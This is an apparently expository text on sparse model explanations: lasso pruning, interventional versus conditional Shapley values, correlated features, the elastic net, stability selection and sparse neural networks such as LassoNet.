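Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, use the lasso to prune a trained EBM. They compute each term's contribution for every training example and use these contributions as features in a lasso, which fits one weight per term. The new model multiplies each term by its weight. They don't allow negative weights, because a negative weight would reverse a term's effect. Terms with zero weight drop out of the model, and their bars disappear from every explanation.

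In the first example, the task was to predict how fast the disease ALS progresses, from 369 features of 1,822 patients. The original EBM had 379 terms and a mean squared error of 0.265 on test data. The lasso kept 19 terms, with little increase in the error.

The lasso kept nine single-feature terms and all ten pair terms, and these 19 terms use 20 features. Each pair term combines a feature called Onset.Delta with a different partner. Shapley values fold interactions into the attributions of single features, as Bordt and von Luxburg explain, so a Shapley explanation of this model can have up to 20 bars. One of these is for Onset.Delta, even though the lasso removed its single-feature term. Many of the 20 features summarise the same measurements; for example, four describe changes in weight and four describe one measure of lung capacity. Adding up the bars for each kind of measurement would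 leave about eight bars.

Their second example predicts which customers own a caravan insurance policy, and it gives a clearer view of the cost in accuracy.

| Model | Terms | Deviance (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| Pruned EBM | 12 | 0.420 | 0.728 |
| Original EBM | 95 | 0.414 | 0.756 |

Deviance is twice the average log loss, and AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random policy holder above a random non-holder. The pruned model keeps about 86% of the improvement in deviance over a model without features, using an eighth of the terms. Among the 800 customers it ranked highest, 134 held a policy, compared with 131 for the original. However, Dahlmann and colleagues acknowledge that they chose $\lambda$ using the test data rather than a separate validation set, so the results for the pruned model are somewhat inflated.

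### Choosing λ

Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by training the model with a range of values and comparing the prediction errors on data not used for training. Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data*, fitted their models to 70% of the data, chose $\lambda$ on another 10%, refitted on both parts together and measured the final accuracy on the remaining 20%. With less data, developers often use cross-validation, in which each part of the training data is used in turn as the validation set.

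This procedure finds the best $\lambda$ for prediction, but the explanation can still be very long. Richland and colleagues predicted traits of 336,442 people in the UK Biobank from 1,080,968 genetic variants. They compared the lasso with uniLasso, a version of the lasso that selects fewer features. In the table, accuracy is the share of variance explained for height and body mass index, and the AUROC for the two diseases.

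| Trait | Variants kept, lasso | Variants kept, uniLasso | Accuracy, lasso | Accuracy, uniLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 55,038 | 34,256 | 0.713 | 0.707 |
| Body mass index | 33,076 | 18,833 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| Asthma | 5,556 | 3,030 | 0.619 | 0.620 |
| Coronary heart disease | 2,615 | 1,009 | 0.758 | 0.757 |

The lasso for height sets 95% of the weights to zero, but a Shapley explanation of one person's predicted height would still have about 55,000 nonzero values. If thousands of variants each have a small effect on a trait, an accurate model has to use many of them, and no penalty will make its explanation readable.

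The sparser model's loss in predictive performance also varies by trait. For heart disease, uniLasso drops more than half of the variants with almost no loss. For body mass index, it explains 10.3% of the variance instead of 11.9%, a relative loss of about an eighth. The figures for height and body mass index include the variance explained by age, sex and ancestry, so the relative loss in the genetic part is larger.

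*Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) introduced uniLasso, which fits a separate regression for each feature and then runs a lasso on these single-feature predictions, without allowing negative weights. A feature that predicts poorly by itself is therefore unlikely to be selected. In 50 simulations with 300 examples and 1,000 features, the lasso kept 54 features on average, with a mean squared error of 0.55, while uniLasso kept 15, with an error of 0.59. The method can fail badly if a feature's effect changes direction once the other features are accounted for. In an example built to show this, its error was about twice the lasso's.

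They argue that with many features there are probably many models with about the same error as the lasso's choice, so it makes sense to pick one that is sparser and easier to interpret. A developer can choose $\lambda$ the same way, by deciding how much accuracy to give up and then taking the largest $\lambda$ that stays within that margin. Another option is to limit the explanation to the number of bars a reader can manage and report how much accuracy is lost. Either way, the developer can measure the loss on validation data before anyone uses the model.

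### Shrinkage and refitting

The lasso model is also less accurate than it could be with the same number of features, because $\lambda$ both removes features and shrinks the coefficients of those that remain. In the five-feature example, removing years in the job requires a $\lambda$ of at least 0.4, which also takes at least 0.4 points off the coefficients for income and savings. *Fast Debiasing of the LASSO Estimator* (2025) notes that the bias from this shrinkage also interferes with confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

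Shrinkage also changes the proportions of an explanation. Income's coefficient is 2.5 times that of savings under least squares, but 3.6 times under the lasso. The lasso explanation is still correct for the lasso model, which adds only 0.7 points for savings, but what the model has learned about applicants is mistaken.

A simple remedy is to use the lasso only to select features and then fit ordinary least squares to those that remain. In the five-feature example, the training mean squared error exceeds that of least squares by the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients.

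| Model | Attributions | Non-zero entries | Extra training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1) | 5 | 0 |
| Lasso | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.76 |
| Lasso, then refitted | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.26 |

Dropping three features adds 0.26 to the error, and shrinking the other two adds 0.50. Refitting removes about two thirds of this extra error without adding a bar to the explanation. The refitting step in the SHAP software moved the omitted features' credit onto the remaining ones, whereas here the developer refits the model itself, so the new attributions describe what the new model does.

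Refitting isn't always an improvement on new data. When the data are noisy, least squares overestimates some coefficients by chance, and shrinkage protects against that. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, therefore test a compromise, a simplified version of the relaxed lasso:

$$w^{\text{relaxed}} = \gamma\, w^{\text{lasso}} + (1 - \gamma)\, w^{\text{refitted}}$$

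The developer chooses $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ together on validation data. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the lender's coefficients would be 2.75 for income and 0.95 for savings, and the other three would remain zero.

Hastie and colleagues compared four methods on simulated data with different amounts of noise. In one setting, with 500 examples and 100 features of which five mattered, the lasso consistently kept many more features than the other methods. This is again because $\lambda$ controls both how many features are kept and how much their coefficients are shrunk. Lasso models with few features have coefficients that are shrunk too far, so tuning on validation data selects a smaller $\lambda$, which lets weak features back in. The relaxed lasso avoided this and was about as sparse as best subset selection, except when the data were very noisy. It was also the most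 accurate method overall, so it is a better default than the plain lasso for a developer who wants short explanations.

Best subset selection puts an L0 constraint on the model itself by looking for the $k$ features that fit the training data best. But there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight features from 100. In one run of this size, a specialised solver found the best set in about three minutes, though Hastie and colleagues usually needed an hour or more for such problems. The lasso took less than a hundredth of a second for 100 values of $\lambda$, and the relaxed lasso took about as long. Best subset selection predicted better than the lasso when noise was low and worse when it was high. Hastie and colleagues consider the noisy case more typical because, in their experience, models of noisy observational data rarely explain half of the variance.

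### Deploying the model that the explanation describes

A sparse explanation is accurate only for the sparse model. Suppose the lender decides with the least-squares model, because it fits slightly better, but writes its letters to applicants from the lasso model. It turns down everyone who scores more than 0.5 points below average. One applicant has average income and savings, but is one standard deviation below average on years in the job and age of the oldest account, and one above on debts. The least-squares model scores this applicant 0.8 points below average, so the lender turns the applicant down.

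The lasso model gives the same applicant an exactly average score and an explanation with no bars, so the lender has no reasons to put in the letter. The reasons for the decision all involve features that the lasso model doesn't use. When the lasso model only explains a decision made by another model, it is a surrogate, like the sparse linear models that LIME fits, and its zeros don't show which features the lender ignored. If the lender also used the lasso model to make the decision, the applicant would be approved.

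An analyst also has to recompute the attributions from the refitted model after any later change, because refitting alters the coefficients. Dahlmann and colleagues' method meets this requirement by editing the EBM itself, so the 19 remaining terms produce both the prediction and its explanation.

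## Correlated features and what a sparse explanation leaves out

The zeros in a lasso model's explanation hold for interventional Shapley values but not for conditional ones, which fill in absent features from their distribution given the present ones. The conditional value of a subset is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If a feature the model doesn't use is correlated with one it does use, knowing the unused feature's value changes the expected prediction, so the unused feature gets a share of the credit.

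### How conditional values undo the sparsity

Suppose a lender's lasso model is $f = 3x_1$, where $x_1$ is income. Savings, $x_2$, has a weight of zero. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8, so the average prediction is 0. For an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both features, the prediction is 3.

| Present features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
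|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 3 | 3 |
| Savings | 0 | 2.4 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The two variants differ only in the third row. People whose savings are one standard deviation above the mean have incomes 0.8 standard deviations above it on average, so their expected prediction is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(3 - 2.4) = 1.8, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2.4 - 0) + \tfrac12(3 - 3) = 1.2$$

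The interventional values are (3, 0). Both explanations satisfy completeness, but the conditional one gives 40% of the credit to a feature that has no effect on the score.

For a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional values are $\phi_1 = 3x_1 - 1.5\rho x_2$ and $\phi_2 = 1.5\rho x_2$, so even a weak correlation gives savings a non-zero entry. Conditional values can also make an explanation longer when there is nothing to explain. An applicant with average income and high savings ($x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$) gets an average score. The interventional explanation is (0, 0), but with $\rho = 0.8$ the conditional one is (−1.2, 1.2).

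In a model with more inputs, a feature gets a conditional Shapley value of zero only if knowing it leaves the expected prediction unchanged whichever other features are known, or if its effects cancel out. Few features in real data meet either condition, so a lasso that uses 12 of 100 features can have 100 nonzero conditional Shapley values.

Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes lasso doesn't use seven of its ten features, but those seven still get non-zero conditional values. Correlation may not be the only cause. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional expectations by averaging predictions over the patients in the data who share the present features' values. If every value is unique to one patient, the first feature added already identifies the patient and gets the whole difference between that patient's prediction and the average. Each of the ten features comes first equally often,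 so each gets a tenth of that difference, even if none of them are correlated. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the attributions for body mass index and sex identical. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues show that an explanation can give credit to a feature the model never used. They used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years, with a linear model of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which was not an input, to the list of features to explain, interventional values gave it no credit, but conditional values gave it a share and reduced the importance of the other four. The analyst's choice of features to list therefore changes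 the explanation, although the model stays the same.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants and found that conditional values had the worst average sparsity rank, 5.68, against 4.40 for interventional values. The ranks varied widely between data sets and models, so conditional values aren't always denser than interventional ones.

The choice of software can determine whether an analyst gets interventional or conditional Shapley values, without the analyst noticing. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP use interventional values by default, while the R package shapr offers many ways to estimate conditional ones.

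### Which near-duplicate the lasso keeps

Interventional values preserve the zeros, but correlation also affects which features get them. Suppose the lender has two records of each applicant's income, one from the employer and one from the bank. Both are standardised, and their correlation is 0.99. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the three models make almost the same predictions, so small differences in the training data determine which weights are fitted.

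Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the two records' associations with the target, with $c_1$ the larger. The lasso drops the second record if

$$c_1 - c_2 \ge (1 - \rho)(c_1 - \lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and associations of 2.50 and 2.47, the gap of 0.03 exceeds the right-hand side, 0.02, so the weights are (2, 0). In another sample the associations could be swapped, and the weights would be (0, 2). If the records are equally informative and the target has a standard deviation of 5 points, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.03 in a sample of 400 applicants. In roughly half of such samples, the lasso would keep only one record.

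An applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both records gets the same score from both models, but one explanation attributes the score entirely to the employer's record and the other entirely to the bank's. Each explanation is correct for its own model, but the record it leaves out still contains information about applicants.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this behaviour, which statisticians had long observed. In their setting, the target depends on an unobserved variable and on a weaker, observed feature. The data contain two equally good proxies for the unobserved variable, each equal to it plus a little noise. As the sample grows and the noise shrinks at a set rate, the lasso tends to select one of the proxies first, and each is equally likely to be chosen. As the penalty falls further, the lasso adds the weaker feature before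 the other proxy.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) overgeneralises this by stating that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation. In the income example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the required gap from 0.02 to 1, so the lasso would keep both records.

Their main theorem, which concerns rankings of features by importance, doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. If a single ranking for both models puts one of the features first, it contradicts one of the models. The only way to keep a single ranking without contradicting either model is to report a tie.

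Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Much of their evidence comes from boosted trees, whose rankings can change when a developer retrains them on the same data with a different random seed. The lasso has no seed, so its selection changes only with the data or $\lambda$. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the order of two features flipped about half the time when their true coefficients were equal, and never when the coefficients differed by 0.2. Higher correlations required a larger difference to keep the order stable, but how much larger is unclear. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the flip rate was 48% in one simulation and zero in another.

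One proposal is to average the absolute SHAP values of 25 or more separately trained models. For the two income models, this would give each record a value of 1. The average is stable, but it is no longer sparse and doesn't describe the model the lender uses.

Conditional values also make the two explanations nearly agree. The values are (1.01, 0.99) for the model that uses the employer's record and (0.99, 1.01) for the other. The ranking still flips, as the theorem requires for any method that follows each model, but a reader would hardly notice. Interventional values, by contrast, change from (2, 0) for the first model to (0, 2) for the second.

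### Proxies for an excluded attribute

Unstable selection matters more when someone audits a model for discrimination. Suppose a lender leaves ethnicity out of its data, and an auditor flags average house prices in the applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for it. The data also include the average loan size at the applicant's nearest branch, which nearly duplicates house prices but which nobody has flagged. If the lasso keeps loan size, house prices get zero in every applicant's explanation, and the model appears to pass the audit. But if members of a minority are on average 0.6 standard deviations lower on both features, a weight of 2 on either feature lowers their average score by 1.2 points.

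Caraker and colleagues argue that when a proxy and another feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit based on one model's SHAP ranking is no more reliable than a coin flip. In their example, the audit flags the proxy if it ranks above the other feature. Auditors could avoid much of the problem by grouping correlated features before looking at the ranking.

Conditional values would expose the proxy in this example. House prices would get almost half of the credit, and ethnicity would get a share if the auditor had data on it and included it among the features. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find proxies, though they note that analysts can also do this by checking correlations directly. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that if a lender has removed a feature to comply with a rule, a non-zero conditional value could make an auditor think the model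 still uses it. The auditor needs to know whether the attribute is an input and whether the scores differ between groups. An interventional value of zero for every applicant is consistent with a model that never uses the attribute. Comparing the groups' average scores answers the second question more directly than either kind of Shapley value.

### The dispute over absent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP approximated these expectations by treating the features as independent. Researchers then disagreed about whether this approximation was a flaw.

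Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that $v(S)$ should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Treating correlated features as independent ignores what the known features reveal about the others, and they warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

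They extended KernelSHAP with several ways to estimate conditional distributions. The simplest assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The absent features, $\bar S$, then have the expected values

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

For a linear model, putting these values into the model gives $v(S)$. For data far from normal, another method gives more weight to training cases that resemble the applicant on the present features. Aas and colleagues found that it worked well when only a few features were present but did worse than the normal-based methods when more were present.

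Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that KernelSHAP's approximation was the right definition all along. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers that the lender enters into the model. In the real world, income may affect savings. Inside the computer, however, someone can change the number for income and leave the number for savings alone. The model's inputs cause its output, so an explanation of the model should describe what happens when those inputs change. In the notation of causal inference, where $\mathrm{do}$ marks a deliberate change, the value of a subset is

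$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The absent features keep their joint distribution, including their correlations with one another, but are made independent of the present features. The analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect each other in the real world.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with conditional values using the model $f = x_1$ and two binary features that are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average, and conditional values give each feature ¼. This doesn't violate Shapley's axioms, because they apply to the function $v$, which depends on the second feature. But the reader wants an explanation of the model, which doesn't use that feature.

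Each side also ran experiments, but these can't settle the dispute because each side scored the methods against its own definition. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional values as the truth. In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, their methods beat the original KernelSHAP whenever the correlation was above 0.05. For a linear model, Janzing and colleagues took $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is exactly the interventional value, as the true contribution, and found that interventional values matched it much better.

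The remaining objection to interventional values is that they use impossible hybrid inputs, such as the applicant with no guarantor whose guarantor has a clean record. These inputs do no harm with a linear model, where a feature's contribution is the same for every hybrid, but they can do harm with neural networks and trees.

### Loan applicants and cancer genes

Chen and colleagues argue that both variants are valid but serve different purposes. Interventional values are "true to the model", and conditional values are "true to the data". They tested each variant in a case where they expected it to work better than the other.

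The first case used loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values. They then followed each ranking, replacing up to ten features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking sometimes placed features high even though they had little or no effect on the prediction.

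This result follows almost directly from the formula. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting feature $i$ to its mean changes them by exactly its interventional value, with the sign reversed. No other ranking could do better on this test. The result does confirm that interventional values show what would change the model's output. An applicant may not be able to produce the same change in practice, because some features can't be changed and changing one may also change others.

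In the second case, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They then trained a lasso on the data and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. At each position in the ranking, more of the causal genes had appeared with conditional values than with interventional values.

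When several genes are strongly correlated, the lasso may drop a causal gene and keep one that isn't causal. The dropped gene's interventional value is then zero for every patient, so the ranking can't recover it. Conditional values give it some credit, but they also credit other correlated genes that aren't causal. A high position therefore makes a gene worth testing but doesn't show that it has an effect.

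A lender writing to an applicant needs the interventional explanation of a sparse model, because the letter has to describe the rule that the lender applied. For a biologist choosing genes to test, however, missing a causal gene can be worse than having a long list. Conditional values can bring back genes that the sparse model dropped, and so can a different penalty.

### The elastic net

The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso's absolute one:

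$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(y^{(m)} - w^\top x^{(m)}\big)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j |w_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

The squared term favours splitting weight between near-duplicate features. The sum of squares is 4 for weights of (2, 0) but 2 for (1, 1), while the sum of absolute values is 2 for both. The table shows the weights for the two income records in the two training samples, with every penalty strength set to 0.5.

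| Penalty | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | (2.00, 0) | (0, 2.00) |
| Ridge | (1.03, 0.97) | (0.97, 1.03) |
| Elastic net | (0.83, 0.77) | (0.77, 0.83) |

The elastic net's explanation hardly changes between samples. Unlike ridge, the elastic net can still remove features. A feature that is uncorrelated with the others gets a weight of zero if its association with the target is below 0.5, as under the lasso.

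In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net and ranked the genes by interventional values. This recovered more causal genes than interventional values did on the lasso, and they judged it about as effective as conditional values on the lasso. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the estimates needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

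The elastic net also improves on conditional values because its extra bars describe features that the model uses, and a zero still means that the model ignores the feature. The explanation is longer, though, because ten near-duplicates can take up ten bars where the lasso might need one. The elastic net's two penalties together shrink the weights more than the lasso does, with the income weights adding up to about 1.6 instead of 2.

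An analyst can shorten the explanation by adding up the attributions of correlated features and showing one bar for each group, as Aas and colleagues propose for Shapley values. For the elastic net, a single income bar would be about 1.6 in both samples. The lender would still have to collect and check both records.

### Stability selection

Stability selection takes the opposite approach and keeps only the features that the lasso selects consistently. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the method in *Stability Selection* (2008). The developer draws a random half of the training data, fits a lasso to it and records which features have non-zero weights, then repeats this many times and keeps each feature whose selection rate reaches a threshold. The usual settings, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), are 100 repetitions and a threshold between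 60% and 90%.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features and the production of vitamin B2 as the target. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could carry information about the target. A lasso with $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation still kept 14 of the shuffled genes. In a sparse explanation of that model, the bars for those 14 genes would reflect only chance. With stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, and all six did when they also varied the penalty on each gene at random.

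The method also limits the expected number of noise features that it keeps. Let $q$ be the average number of features that the lasso selects from a half-sample, $\pi$ the threshold and $V$ the number of noise features that pass it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 1,000 features and an average of ten selected, the bound is 0.125 at a threshold of 90% and 0.5 at 60%. The proof assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all noise features are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption often fails when some noise features are correlated with useful ones. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduces a version that also fits the lasso to the other half of the data each time. The same bound then holds for any number of repetitions, including one.

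Stability selection makes explanations shorter, but it can remove important information. If ten features are equally good proxies for the same thing and the lasso selects one at random each time, each has a selection rate of about 10%. All ten fall below the threshold, and the model loses the information they share. Faletto and Bien simulated a similar case with 200 examples and 100 features. Ten features were proxies with a correlation of 0.9 with an important hidden variable, ten had weak effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any proxy was more useful for prediction than any other feature, but many of the weak features had higher selection rates than the proxies. For most model sizes, the features chosen by stability selection gave worse predictions than those chosen by the lasso alone.

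Their remedy is to count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group of correlated features. If that count passes the threshold, a weighted average of the group's members enters the model as a single feature. Each member's weight can be based on how often the lasso selected it. The developer has to know or estimate the groups in advance, and the average may use all ten proxies. The model's explanation then has one bar for the group or ten for the original features. A developer who wants the model to use fewer inputs can keep a single proxy instead, but the average usually predicts better because the noise in the proxies partly cancels out.

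## Penalising the weights of a neural network

The lasso removes a feature from a linear model by setting one weight to zero. In a neural network, training has to set the feature's whole column of first-layer weights to zero. An L1 penalty on the whole network doesn't aim for this. It adds up the absolute weights of every layer,

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{k,j}|W^l_{kj}|$$

so shrinking a weight by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount wherever that weight is.

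Suppose the penalty changes the first-layer weights of the earlier two-unit network to (1.0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.3). Half of the weights are now zero, but every feature still has a path to the output. The gradient is (2.0, 0, 0) when only the first unit is on, but (2.0, 0.4, 0.3) when both are on. If training had instead set only the third feature's two weights to zero, the network would have fewer zeros but would no longer use that feature.

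In a larger network, scattered zeros are even less likely to remove a feature. If the first layer has 100 units and 90% of its weights are set to zero at random, only about one feature in 38,000 would lose all its connections. At 99%, about 37% of features would. Training doesn't place zeros at random, and useless features probably lose more weights than useful ones, but one remaining weight is enough to keep a feature in the explanation.

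In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) use networks that are sparse in every layer, but they still need a separate step to choose features. Training starts from random sparse connections, then repeatedly drops some and adds the same number elsewhere. They then rank the inputs by either the sum of their absolute first-layer weights or the average size of their gradients, and keep the top $K$. With the gradient ranking, the sparse network chose better features than a dense one on 11 of 18 data sets, judged by the accuracy of a new classifier trained on them. A developer can use the ranking to build a smaller model, but the sparse network itself can still use the inputs below the cut-off.

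### Removing all of a feature's weights together

A developer can restrict the L1 penalty to the first layer, where it can remove a feature, but the penalty still treats each weight separately. If 100 first-layer weights of 0.1 remain, the penalty is $10\lambda$ whether they all belong to one feature or to 100 different ones.

The group lasso, which could remove all 50 region columns from a linear model, fits this problem better. Here each group consists of all the weights that leave one feature:

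$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(W^1_{ki}\big)^2}$$

If the 100 weights belong to 100 features, this penalty is also $10\lambda$. If they all belong to one feature, it is only $\lambda$. The group lasso therefore favours networks that use a few features heavily over networks that use many features a little. It can also hold a feature's whole column at zero. No small change to the column reduces the total loss if

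$$\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^1_{ki}}\right)^2} < \lambda$$

This is the counterpart of the lasso's condition $|r_j| \le \lambda$. It is a weaker guarantee because a network's loss isn't convex, so a large change might still help.

If only the first layer is penalised, rescaling the weights can lower the penalty without changing the network's predictions. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias halves its output, and doubling its outgoing weights makes up for this. Doing this for every unit in the first layer halves the penalty. A developer can prevent this by adding some weight decay to the later layers, which penalises large outgoing weights.

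### Reaching exactly zero

The right penalty isn't enough if the training method can't produce exact zeros. In plain gradient descent, an L1 penalty moves each weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ at every step. Suppose $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and a weight is useless for prediction, so that only the penalty moves it. Starting from 0.0025, it goes to 0.0015, 0.0005 and −0.0005, then alternates between the last two values. A smaller step size makes the jumps smaller but doesn't end them.

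A proximal step handles the penalty separately. Training first takes an ordinary gradient step on the error alone and then applies soft-thresholding to the result, with $\eta\lambda$ as the threshold. The same weight now goes from 0.0025 to 0.0015, 0.0005 and 0. It stays there as long as the error's derivative with respect to it is no larger than $\lambda$ in magnitude. For the group lasso, the step shortens a feature's whole column of weights. With $\tilde W_i$ for the column after the gradient step, the rule is

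$$W_i \leftarrow \max\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{\|\tilde W_i\|_2},\; 0\right)\tilde W_i$$

A column with weights (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05. If $\eta\lambda = 0.01$ and only the penalty acts on the column, its length shrinks by 0.01 at each step, and both weights reach zero at the fifth step.

A developer who has trained a network without proximal steps can set its tiny weights to zero by hand. That changes the model, so the developer has to recheck its accuracy and deploy the edited version.

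### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, build on work by Feng and Simon, who applied the group lasso to a network's input weights in 2017. LassoNet adds a direct linear connection from each feature to the output, alongside the ordinary network $g_W$:

$$f(x) = \theta^\top x + g_W(x)$$

Training minimises the error plus an L1 penalty on the direct weights, with a limit on each feature's first-layer weights:

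$$\min_{\theta, W}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta, W) + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |W^1_{kj}| \le M|\theta_j| \text{ for every unit } k$$

If a feature's direct weight is zero, all its first-layer weights must be zero, so the feature has no effect on the network's output. The constant $M$ controls how much of a feature's effect can be nonlinear. With $M = 0$ the model is an ordinary lasso, and with a very large $M$ it is close to an unrestricted network. At the default of 10, a feature with a direct weight of 0.05 can have first-layer weights of up to 0.5.

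The limit could be a problem for features with little linear effect, such as one that raises the score at both extremes and lowers it in between. A soft-thresholding step on $\theta_j$ alone would soon remove such a feature. LassoNet's proximal step considers all the feature's weights together and removes it only if

$$|\theta_j| + M\sum_k|W^1_{kj}| \le \eta\lambda$$

For example, let $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and $M = 10$, and suppose a feature has a direct weight of 0.05 and a weight of 0.4 into a single hidden unit. Thresholding the direct weight alone would set it to zero. LassoNet's step shrinks the two weights to about 0.039 and 0.39, so the feature stays in the model.

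LassoNet starts from a fully trained dense network, then raises $\lambda$ by a small factor at a time until no features are left. Each stage starts from the previous network, so training the whole range of models takes little more computation than training one. Starting from a sparse network and adding features, as lasso software usually does, led to higher test error. In a test on Boston house prices, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features. The model with the lowest test error used 13 features, 12 of them real.

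They also selected 50 features from each of six data sets and trained a new network with one hidden layer on them.

| Data set | Features | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 77 | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 784 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| ISOLET spoken letters | 617 | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| COIL-20 objects | 400 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
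| Smartphone activity | 561 | 85.3% | 84.9% |

LassoNet matched or beat three other selection methods on every data set. Accuracy fell by half a point or less on two of the data sets and by almost seven points on the spoken letters. An explanation of one of these smaller networks can still have 50 non-zero entries, which is a lot to read.

Selecting pixels makes sense on MNIST because the digits are centred. Lemhadri and colleagues point out that in ordinary photographs the same pixel shows something different in each image, so no fixed set of pixels would be enough.

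### Adversarial training

Chalasani and colleagues found that a training method designed for a different purpose can make attributions sparser than an L1 penalty does. Adversarial training protects a classifier against small, deliberate changes to its input. At each step, it shifts every training example in the direction that increases the loss most, by at most $\varepsilon$ per feature, and trains on the shifted version:

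$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i}\; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y;\, w)\right]$$

For a one-layer model, the worst shift has a simple formula. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and the loss be $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum and $g$ is a function that never decreases. For logistic regression, $g(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$. The loss is largest when $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is smallest, so the worst shift moves each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against its weight's contribution:

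$$\delta_i = -y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\varepsilon$$

This lowers $y\langle w, x\rangle$ by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ for each feature, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in total, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of absolute weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

With weights of (2, −1, 0.1) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst shift lowers $y\langle w, x\rangle$ by 0.31. If a model relies on many weak features, an attacker can shift all of them, and each shift adds to the total decrease.

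The L1 norm is inside the loss, so the strength of its effect varies between examples. An ordinary L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with constant strength $\lambda$. Here the push from each example is $\varepsilon g'$, where $g'$ is the slope of $g$ at that example. For logistic regression, $g'$ is the probability the model gives the wrong label after the shift. An example with a 60% chance of the wrong label pushes 30 times as hard as one with a 2% chance.

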